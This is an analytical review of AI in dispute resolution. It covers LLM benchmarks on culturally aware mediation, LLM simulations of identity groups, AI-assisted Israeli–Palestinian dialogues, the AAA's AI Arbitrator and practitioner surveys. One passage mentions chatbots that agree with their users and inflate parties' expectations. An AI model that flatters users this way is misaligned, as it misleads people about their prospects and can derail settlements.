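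The researchers built their conversations from differences between countries in the World Values Survey. They tested six LLMs on when to step in and what to say. To evaluate what the models said, they measured how many stages the speaker advanced, averaged over the rest of the conversation.

| Model | Chose the right moment | Same, reasoning step by step | Stages advanced without guidance | Stages advanced with guidance |
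|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.8% | 18.9% | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 17.6% | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% | 6.3% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 5.7% | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 18.2% | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The paper summarises accuracy on timing as below 33%, although two of the models scored slightly higher. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for five of the six models. The researchers attribute this to the models' habit of picking an early turn. Five of the six models picked turns that contained fewer signs of conflict than the other turns.

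They attribute the weak replies to the speaker's stage fading from a model's internal activity as it writes. After an unguided reply, a simple classifier could still read the stage from that activity 83% of the time, compared with about 99% when the prompt had included the guidance for that stage. Gemma fits this explanation poorly, because guidance kept the stage fully readable in its internal activity but didn't measurably improve its replies. A model evidently has to use the information as well as retain it.

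All six models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The labels are also uncertain, since people accepted GPT-4o-mini's choice of stage only 72.6% of the time overall and 57.9% for Denial.

A deeper problem is that the scale is prescriptive. It places speakers who say some values are universal at an early stage, although many human-rights lawyers would say the same and have good arguments for it. Two neighbours could also settle a noise dispute without either coming to see the other's customs as equally valid, and the scale would record no progress. The researchers warn against using the model to suppress legitimate disagreement by labelling it ethnocentric.

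### Do LLMs portray people as they see themselves?

A mediator that knows only a disputant's name and country is likely to guess the rest. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well LLMs make such guesses, using 16 American identities and 3,200 human participants. They compared the LLMs' answers with those of each group's members and of outsiders imitating them.

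When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the LLMs often sounded more like people outside the group than like its members. The researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. The LLMs were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. They were also closer in 23 for white people, so the problem isn't limited to minorities. The effect didn't appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

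In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A visually impaired person's opinion of immigration probably has little to do with pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely identifies its author, and people outside a group write much of the text that mentions it. Giving the model a name typical of the group instead of the group's label usually brought its answers closer to what Black participants had written, but didn't close the gap.

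The LLMs also made groups too uniform. When asked a question 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the answer scale. These were 2023 models, but the researchers expected the problem to last as long as training rewarded the most likely text. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) supports them, reporting that LLMs often give very similar answers when playing groups that differ a lot in real life.

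Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of such errors. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six LLMs write 540 stories set in different parts of India, and 108 people with experience of those places marked the mistakes. They found at least one mistake in 88% of the stories, and about five per story on average. One story from an earlier stage of the project presented *khakhra*, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. When the researchers turned the marked mistakes into direct questions, the LLMs answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they often knew the facts they had got wrong in the stories.

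This resembles the diagnosis in *CC-Mediation*, and it suggests a simple precaution. A program could list the cultural assumptions in its draft message and question each one before sending it. But a direct question points to the detail that needs checking, which a model writing freely has to find without that help. The lower score in Indian languages also means that the check would work worst where the stories contained more mistakes.

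### Two hours of questions

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how much interviewing people helps a model predict their answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. An LLM then tried to predict each person's answers to a long-running national survey. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

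| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details predicted people's answers barely better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview closed nearly half of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic prediction and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closed about two thirds of it. This is strong evidence for asking people about themselves, and shows that an AI system can conduct the interview.

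However, the extra information didn't help predict what people would do in games with real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeat choices. The simulated people remained too rational. A mediator that has interviewed Joe thoroughly might therefore know what he thinks about friendship but still misjudge which offer he will refuse out of pride.

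### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project involving more than 100 peacebuilders from different sides of a war. They took part in online dialogues organised with the Alliance for Middle East Peace between April and July 2024. The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides, because the last group might not fully identify with either of the others. Each side first held its own dialogue, and then all three met.

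In each dialogue, participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. One of the measures for picking out promising statements was the *lowest* level of agreement on any side:

score of a statement = min(agreement on side 1, side 2, side 3)

A statement's score is its lowest level of agreement on any side, so one with 95%, 90% and 60% agreement scores 60 and ranks below one with 75% on every side. The size of each side doesn't affect the score. GPT-4 models then condensed the selected statements, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. Local language experts compared the results with the originals, representatives of every side reviewed them, and the participants voted on the final versions.

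The organisers also tested whether the instructions to the LLM should be in English. Native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic compared versions of the output without knowing how each was made. They always preferred the version produced with instructions and examples in their own language.

Human reviewers supplied the most interesting interpretation. Israeli Jewish participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a line that the other side must not cross. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would also stop anyone from explaining why the attack happened. They therefore distinguished justifying the attack, which meant claiming that it was morally right, from explaining it, which meant analysing its causes. Participants could then say that they wouldn't justify something but could explain it. The organisers couldn't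 have learned from a dictionary that this distinction would decide whether people could keep talking.

In the joint dialogue, about 120 people approved five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement on every side. They ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to people in the region got at least 84% agreement. Konya and colleagues call this a case study and acknowledge its limits. The participants already worked for peace, the organisers published only selected results, and no comparison group tried to do the same without AI. The participants also could not carry out a ceasefire themselves. The project shows that a process with many human checks can produce statements that all sides endorse during a war, but it does not show how much the LLM contributed.

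### Reading about people or asking them

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of *thick description*, an account of behaviour that includes what it means to the people involved. A thin description of a wink reports only that an eyelid moved, which would be equally true of a twitch. Until recently only people could write and read thick descriptions, so large institutions relied on numbers instead. Kommers and colleagues argue that LLMs can now do part of this writing and reading on a large scale.

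In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) doubts that developers can extract values from behaviour or stated preferences, because values take shape as people live together. Anthropologists often spend one to three years sharing a community's daily life to understand it. Schmer-Galunder concedes that this is impractical for AI developers and wants the affected communities to have the authority to interpret their own practices.

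Taylor's essay supports the optimists more than one might expect. If the language of bargaining helps make bargaining what it is, a model trained on millions of conversations of people bargaining has learned from the practice as well as from descriptions of it. Anthropologists have also lived among people and misunderstood them, as Schmer-Galunder points out in discussing the discipline's service to colonial governments. So taking part in a community doesn't guarantee understanding it, and an LLM's reading of widely shared customs is probably a decent start.

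But text about a group is a poor guide to the particular people in a dispute, as the results from Park and colleagues indicate. Their interviews were also text, so the difference came from whose words the model had. A mediator can get the disputants' own words by asking them, without a year of fieldwork.

However, a mediator cannot gain standing with disputants by learning from text. In a mediation course that Loode taught, students role-played a dispute about an overhanging tree, which the neighbours had taken to a mediation centre. One international student struggled with his part. He explained that people in his home country would ask a relative or a neighbour from the same street to lead the discussion, and that bringing in an outsider would make everyone lose face. An AI mediator might understand that custom perfectly and still be unsuitable because it is an outsider.

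### What a grounded mediator would do

In the dispute over the tree, a program could begin by asking each neighbour who would normally deal with a problem like this. If both named the same uncle, the program could offer to help him prepare instead of mediating itself. It might suggest questions to ask or options from similar disputes elsewhere, and he would decide which were suitable.

If the neighbours did want the program to mediate, it should ask about the words and acts that matter most. If one of them demands an apology, for example, the program could ask what it would have to include, who should be present, and whether accepting it would mean giving up a claim for the damaged fence. The program could then tell each neighbour what it has understood and invite corrections. Questions like these would be just as useful to Marta and Joe, since two people from the same town can disagree about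 what a note on a fridge means.

The people concerned should also help decide what counts as good mediation. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, held workshops in South Asia where people worked out how to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) turns community members' knowledge into criteria that an AI judge can apply. Developers could do the same for mediation by asking community mediators to write the criteria and review a sample of the AI judge's decisions.

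Members of a community will disagree about these criteria. The elders might praise a mediation that the young women thought unfair, and averaging their ratings would hide this. The minimum score from the peacebuilders' dialogues would show it, if the developers had asked the women separately.

A program that learns local customs also has to account for what it does with that knowledge. Loode recounts a workshop in Vanuatu where Australian facilitators wrote participants' ideas on large sheets of paper on the wall. At the end of the first day, the customary chiefs asked where their knowledge would go and what they would get in return. Such knowledge has a spiritual side in Vanuatu, and the chiefs feared that the visitors might take it to Australia overnight. Local co-facilitators reassured them that it would still be on the wall in the morning. A company that stores such conversations on its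 own servers, and may train its next model on them, would find it harder to promise that the knowledge won't be taken away.

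## Use in practice and what practitioners say

Dispute-resolution organisations have to make promises about clients' information, and some now use AI. The most ambitious product comes from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926 that offers arbitration and mediation. Its AI Arbitrator drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review and sign.

### The AI Arbitrator

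The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator service on 3 November 2025. At first the service took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without hearing witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) adds that claims were limited to $25,000 each and that the AAA reports training the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

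Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case runs roughly like this:

1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. The other party has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back.
2. The parties take turns submitting arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each turn. The AI summarises each submission, and the party that made it checks the summary.
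3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both parties comment on it.
4. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the AAA's roster, reviews this material and the parties' comments. The AI then analyses each issue.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says on its *AI Arbitrator* web page that only the human decides the case, but under the rules the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision". Both can be accurate, but an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may find it easier to approve than to disagree. The award is normally due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, so the human has about a week to consider them and check the analysis and the draft. Mondaq's *Would You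 Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* observes that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how thorough this check must be. The parties see the summaries but never the AI's analysis or draft award, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could answer part of this worry with data it probably has. Its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides addressed to the United Nations' trade law commission, lists human edits among the ways the AAA monitors the system. The AAA could publish how often arbitrators reverse the draft. A low rate could mean either good drafts or careless arbitrators. To find out which, the AAA could give arbitrators some old cases with deliberate errors in the drafts.

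The reported savings should also be treated with caution. In September 2025 Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), projected that costs would fall by 30% to 50% and time by 25% to 30%, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). An information sheet the AAA issued in October put the savings at 35% or more in cost and 20% to 25% in time (American Arbitration Association, 2025). The AAA now presents the October figures as early results from the AI Arbitrator. But the sheet came out almost a month before the service opened, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had produced no awards by March 2026, so the figures must originally have come from tests or estimates. Short, fixed deadlines, which the AAA could impose without AI, could also explain some of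 the time saved.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, attributes the lack of arbitration awards partly to the need for both parties to consent. In *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, Simson (2026) found lawyers excited about the tool but often reluctant to be the first to use it. The AAA has since extended the tool to commercial disputes, but still only those with two parties and no witnesses. As of early December 2026, its web page for the tool lists several prizes the product has won but not the number of arbitration awards it has issued.

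### Deciding before mediating

All of this is adjudication, even when both sides agree to it. However, the rules let the parties pause a case for 30 days to try mediation, or agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI tool for mediation has a much smaller role. The Agreement to Mediate Builder, launched in May (AAA, 2026), drafts the contract that parties sign before a mediation begins and takes no part in the mediation itself. Lack of demand for mediation doesn't explain this limited role, since the AAA's commercial mediation filings rose by 15% in 2025 and its consumer mediation filings by 79%.

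Automating decisions before mediation makes practical sense. A documents-only case arrives as a complete file, whereas a mediator has to get the useful facts from people. Past awards also give developers worked examples with reasons, while mediation transcripts are scarce. The AAA could also check its system against completed cases before launch. An AI mediator is hard to test this way because nobody knows what the parties would have accepted from a different mediator.

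The American Arbitration Association has automated deciding disputes sooner than mediating them, but private companies have often done the reverse. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, a review of the field by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, describes an early online system that eBay built for buyers and sellers, which used automation successfully long before LLMs. Smartsettle ONE and Mediator.ai likewise aim at settlements, not rulings. The review also reports that most courts still shy away from AI decision-making.

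### Sixty thousand pages and ten questions

Human mediators have started using AI in their cases. The most detailed account is the American Arbitration Association's article *AI in the Mediation Room* (June 2026), which describes a dispute over three highway contracts. The contractor claimed more than $34 million for delays, extra labour and other costs. Talks had been stuck for over a year, and the two sides had produced more than 60,000 pages of documents.

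The mediator used AI to find facts that both sides' documents agreed on, the most valuable disputed items, and points where the parties were closer to agreement than they sounded. The mediator then used these findings to write up to ten questions for each side. Each side could amend its questions before the other saw them, and both then answered in writing. They settled for $20 million after two days of mediation.

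The case is a believable example of AI doing what it is good at, and letting the parties amend the questions was a sensible safeguard. But it is a single success that the AAA chose to publish, without naming the parties, and there is no way to know what the mediator would have achieved with a junior lawyer's summaries. The two-day figure also excludes preparation. The article describes mediation as a search for creative solutions that expand what is available, but the only outcome it reports is a sum of money between zero and the amount claimed.

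Other uses are easier to list than to evaluate. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution, which covers mediation and arbitration) mentions chatbots that give free legal information, tools that draft letters of demand or mediate issues, and AI coaches that prepare parties for mediation. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite Amica, an online service with AI-supported negotiation for separating couples in Australia, but the example doesn't show how many couples settle or whether their agreements last. In peace work, the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues of 2024 are a documented case, but the participants were peacebuilders drafting shared demands, not governments negotiating a treaty.

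### Predicting what a court would do

Some practitioners use AI to estimate what a dispute is worth. *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's mediation blog, describes a series of prompts that lead an LLM from a case summary, through the possible trial outcomes and their probabilities, to a proposed settlement.

The central step is an expected value calculation. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning £100,000, and a trial would cost each side £15,000 that it can't recover. Going to court is then worth

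0.6 × £100,000 − £15,000 = £45,000

to the claimant on average, and would cost the defendant

0.6 × £100,000 + £15,000 = £75,000

Any settlement between £45,000 and £75,000 is better for both of them than a trial, if they don't mind risk and care only about money.

The blogger tried the prompts on twelve anonymised disputes that had already settled, and in every one the LLM's figure was within 10% of the real settlement. The blogger got this result after carefully refining the prompts. If the refining used the same twelve disputes, the test mostly shows that prompts can be tuned to fit them. Similar accuracy on new disputes would be remarkable, but even if the forecast were perfect, the parties would still need to be persuaded. The blogger suspects that most people wouldn't trust the number, and that a long day of negotiation helps convince them that the last offer on the table is the best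 they will get.

A party can now buy a similar forecast from the AAA. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to produce a non-binding decision from one party's submissions. The AAA suggests using it to plan strategy or to inform a settlement or mediation. This could make a stubborn client more realistic, but a simulation based on only one side's documents could easily be too favourable to that side. If the claimant's simulation puts the chance of winning at 80% and the defendant's puts it at 30%, the claimant will want at least £65,000 and the defendant will offer no more than £45,000. The forecasts alone will have eliminated the range of possible deals.

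Mediators already meet people whom a chatbot has encouraged in this way. In *MedAItion*, an American Arbitration Association magazine column, some mediators describe running the scenario through AI together with the party. They change the facts slightly and have it produce the other side's view as well. This seems a good use of a tool that tends to agree with its user, because the mediator makes sure it also receives the other side's account.

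### What practitioners and parties think

The best numbers on professional use come from a late 2024 survey of the National Academy of Arbitrators, an American and Canadian body. Cameron (2026), in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, reports that 219 of about 600 members replied, and 87% of those did not use AI in their work as neutrals. The most common first reaction to using AI was outright rejection, at 28%. Another 17% mentioned a lack of knowledge or comfort, 15% ethics and trust, and 11% their approaching retirement. One respondent wrote, "I would never use it - never. I do my own work."

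The survey probably understates how many neutrals use AI now, because its respondents were arbitrators with an average age well over 70 who answered two years ago. A quarter of them were at least somewhat open to AI.

The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) also found that 92% of the AI users had used it in arbitration and 22% in mediation. This is weak support for the idea that AI is adopted for deciding disputes before mediating them, because the academy's members naturally do more arbitration. There were also only about 28 AI users (13% of 219), so the 22% is about six people.

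Practitioners are fairly consistent about what they would delegate to AI. Cameron asked 15 arbitrators in southern California, and three thought AI could usefully summarise testimony or long exhibits. One admitted to using it this way, and none admitted to drafting an award with it. One explained that the parties had bargained for the arbitrator's own reasons, not an AI's. By contrast, the AI Arbitrator writes the reasons and a human checks them.

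There is less information about mediators. Sarah Cole, a law professor, asked members of the International Academy of Mediators how they use AI and whether they worry about undermining their role, breaching confidentiality or discouraging parties (Cole 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Mediation*). *MedAItion* reports that about 36 of roughly 200 conference attendees responded. Several mediation firms had added a clause about AI to their standard agreements, and the mediators who used such clauses reported no objections. That is mildly encouraging, but parties who dislike the clause may sign it anyway or hire someone else without explaining why.

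The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Use may build trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust a tool are also more likely to use it. A survey that followed the same people over time could separate these explanations.

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy find that people in disputes tend to value AI for accuracy, consistency and impartiality, and humans for empathy, discretion and the chance to be heard. Preferences depend on the setting, for example whether a divorce case is about money or emotional matters, and whether the process is mediation or arbitration. In one experiment they cite, people rated an algorithm as less fair than a human judge. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the difference, and the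 lack of a chance to tell their story for only 2%. This suggests that better performance might win people over, at least in court. Being heard may matter more in mediation, where the parties come to talk. Much of the research also predates advanced LLMs, which can sound much more empathetic than the systems people had in mind.

### Confidentiality, neutrality and consent

Mediators who put a client's bids, costs and private admissions into an AI system have to know where that material goes. The AAA's *AI in the Mediation Room* advises them to tell the parties which tools they will use and for what, to use only secure platforms, and to make sure that nobody trains an "external" model on the data. The word "external" leaves open whether a provider may train its own model. The AAA, for example, trained the AI Arbitrator on its own past awards. Arbitration awards are usually confidential, and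 Mondaq's article speculates that the AAA regards internal use as exempt. Parties to a mediation speak more freely, so they would have more reason to object, and a plain promise not to train any model on their words would be safer.

Whoever configures the system influences what counts as a reasonable outcome. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* warns that mediation could become one-size-fits-all, with values that come from the technology industry instead of from mediators. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er says that past awards contain their authors' biases, and that a system trained on them may also resist a legal argument that appears in none of them.

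Human mediators have biases and house styles too, and nobody can audit those. The AAA responds to such worries with governance, including audits, monitoring and the power to pause the system, and says that parties should be able to limit or decline AI features. This helps, but parties can't sensibly decline a feature because of a bias they don't know about. In mediation, a provider could address this more directly by showing both parties the AI's instructions and letting them object, much as the highway mediator let both sides amend the questions. A tenant who wants a repair that the law already guarantees, for example, would probably want to know if the instructions favour compromise.

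Parties to an arbitration consent before anyone knows the result, so they need to understand the process in advance. Er wants institutions to disclose how much the AI does and what data it was trained on, and not to let parties waive that disclosure. In mediation, the right to refuse the final terms protects parties well against a bad proposal, but less well against a mediator that has misled them or worn them down.

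*Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* raises the possibility of a two-tier system, in which richer parties get an experienced human mediator and poorer ones get a program. The poorer parties would then have consented only because they couldn't afford anything else. A decent AI mediator would arguably still be an improvement for the many who now get no help at all, as long as someone checks that it works well and the parties can still reach a person when it fails.

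### Who answers for a bad result

According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the human arbitrator is responsible for an award that the AI has drafted. This responsibility is mostly professional. Under the AAA's rules, neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case, and within the process a party can ask them to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. A party can still challenge the award in court, but according to National Law Review, no court had considered by May 2026 whether an AI-assisted award is enforceable. Er expects some losing parties to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision.

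Responsibility for a mediated agreement can be unclear even though the parties sign it themselves. If an AI's summary leaves out a warranty that the contractor had offered, the owner may settle for less without knowing about the offer. The AAA's article says that mediators must check every AI output before using it and calls this the standard of care. This is sound advice, and Cameron supports it by noting that since 2023, courts around the world have written more than 700 decisions about material that AI invented. But a mediator who adopts AI because 60,000 pages are too many to read can't check a summary against all of them. It is more realistic to have each side check the parts that concern it, as the AI Arbitrator does.

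An AI mediator working alone would have no professional licence to lose, so the company that runs it would have to answer for its mistakes. Dechert reports that New York legislators were considering a bill to make chatbot operators liable for output that amounts to practising law without a licence. An evaluative mediator comes close to practising law when it predicts how a judge would rule, but a program that only asks Marta why she studies in the living room does not.

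The European Union's AI Act draws a similar distinction. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. An explanatory passage in the Act limits the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and excludes purely administrative help. A tool like the AI Arbitrator would very likely count as high-risk if a provider offered it in Europe. A facilitative AI mediator is harder to classify, because a signed settlement has legal effects even if the program never applied any law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were due to apply to dispute resolution in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December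 2027.
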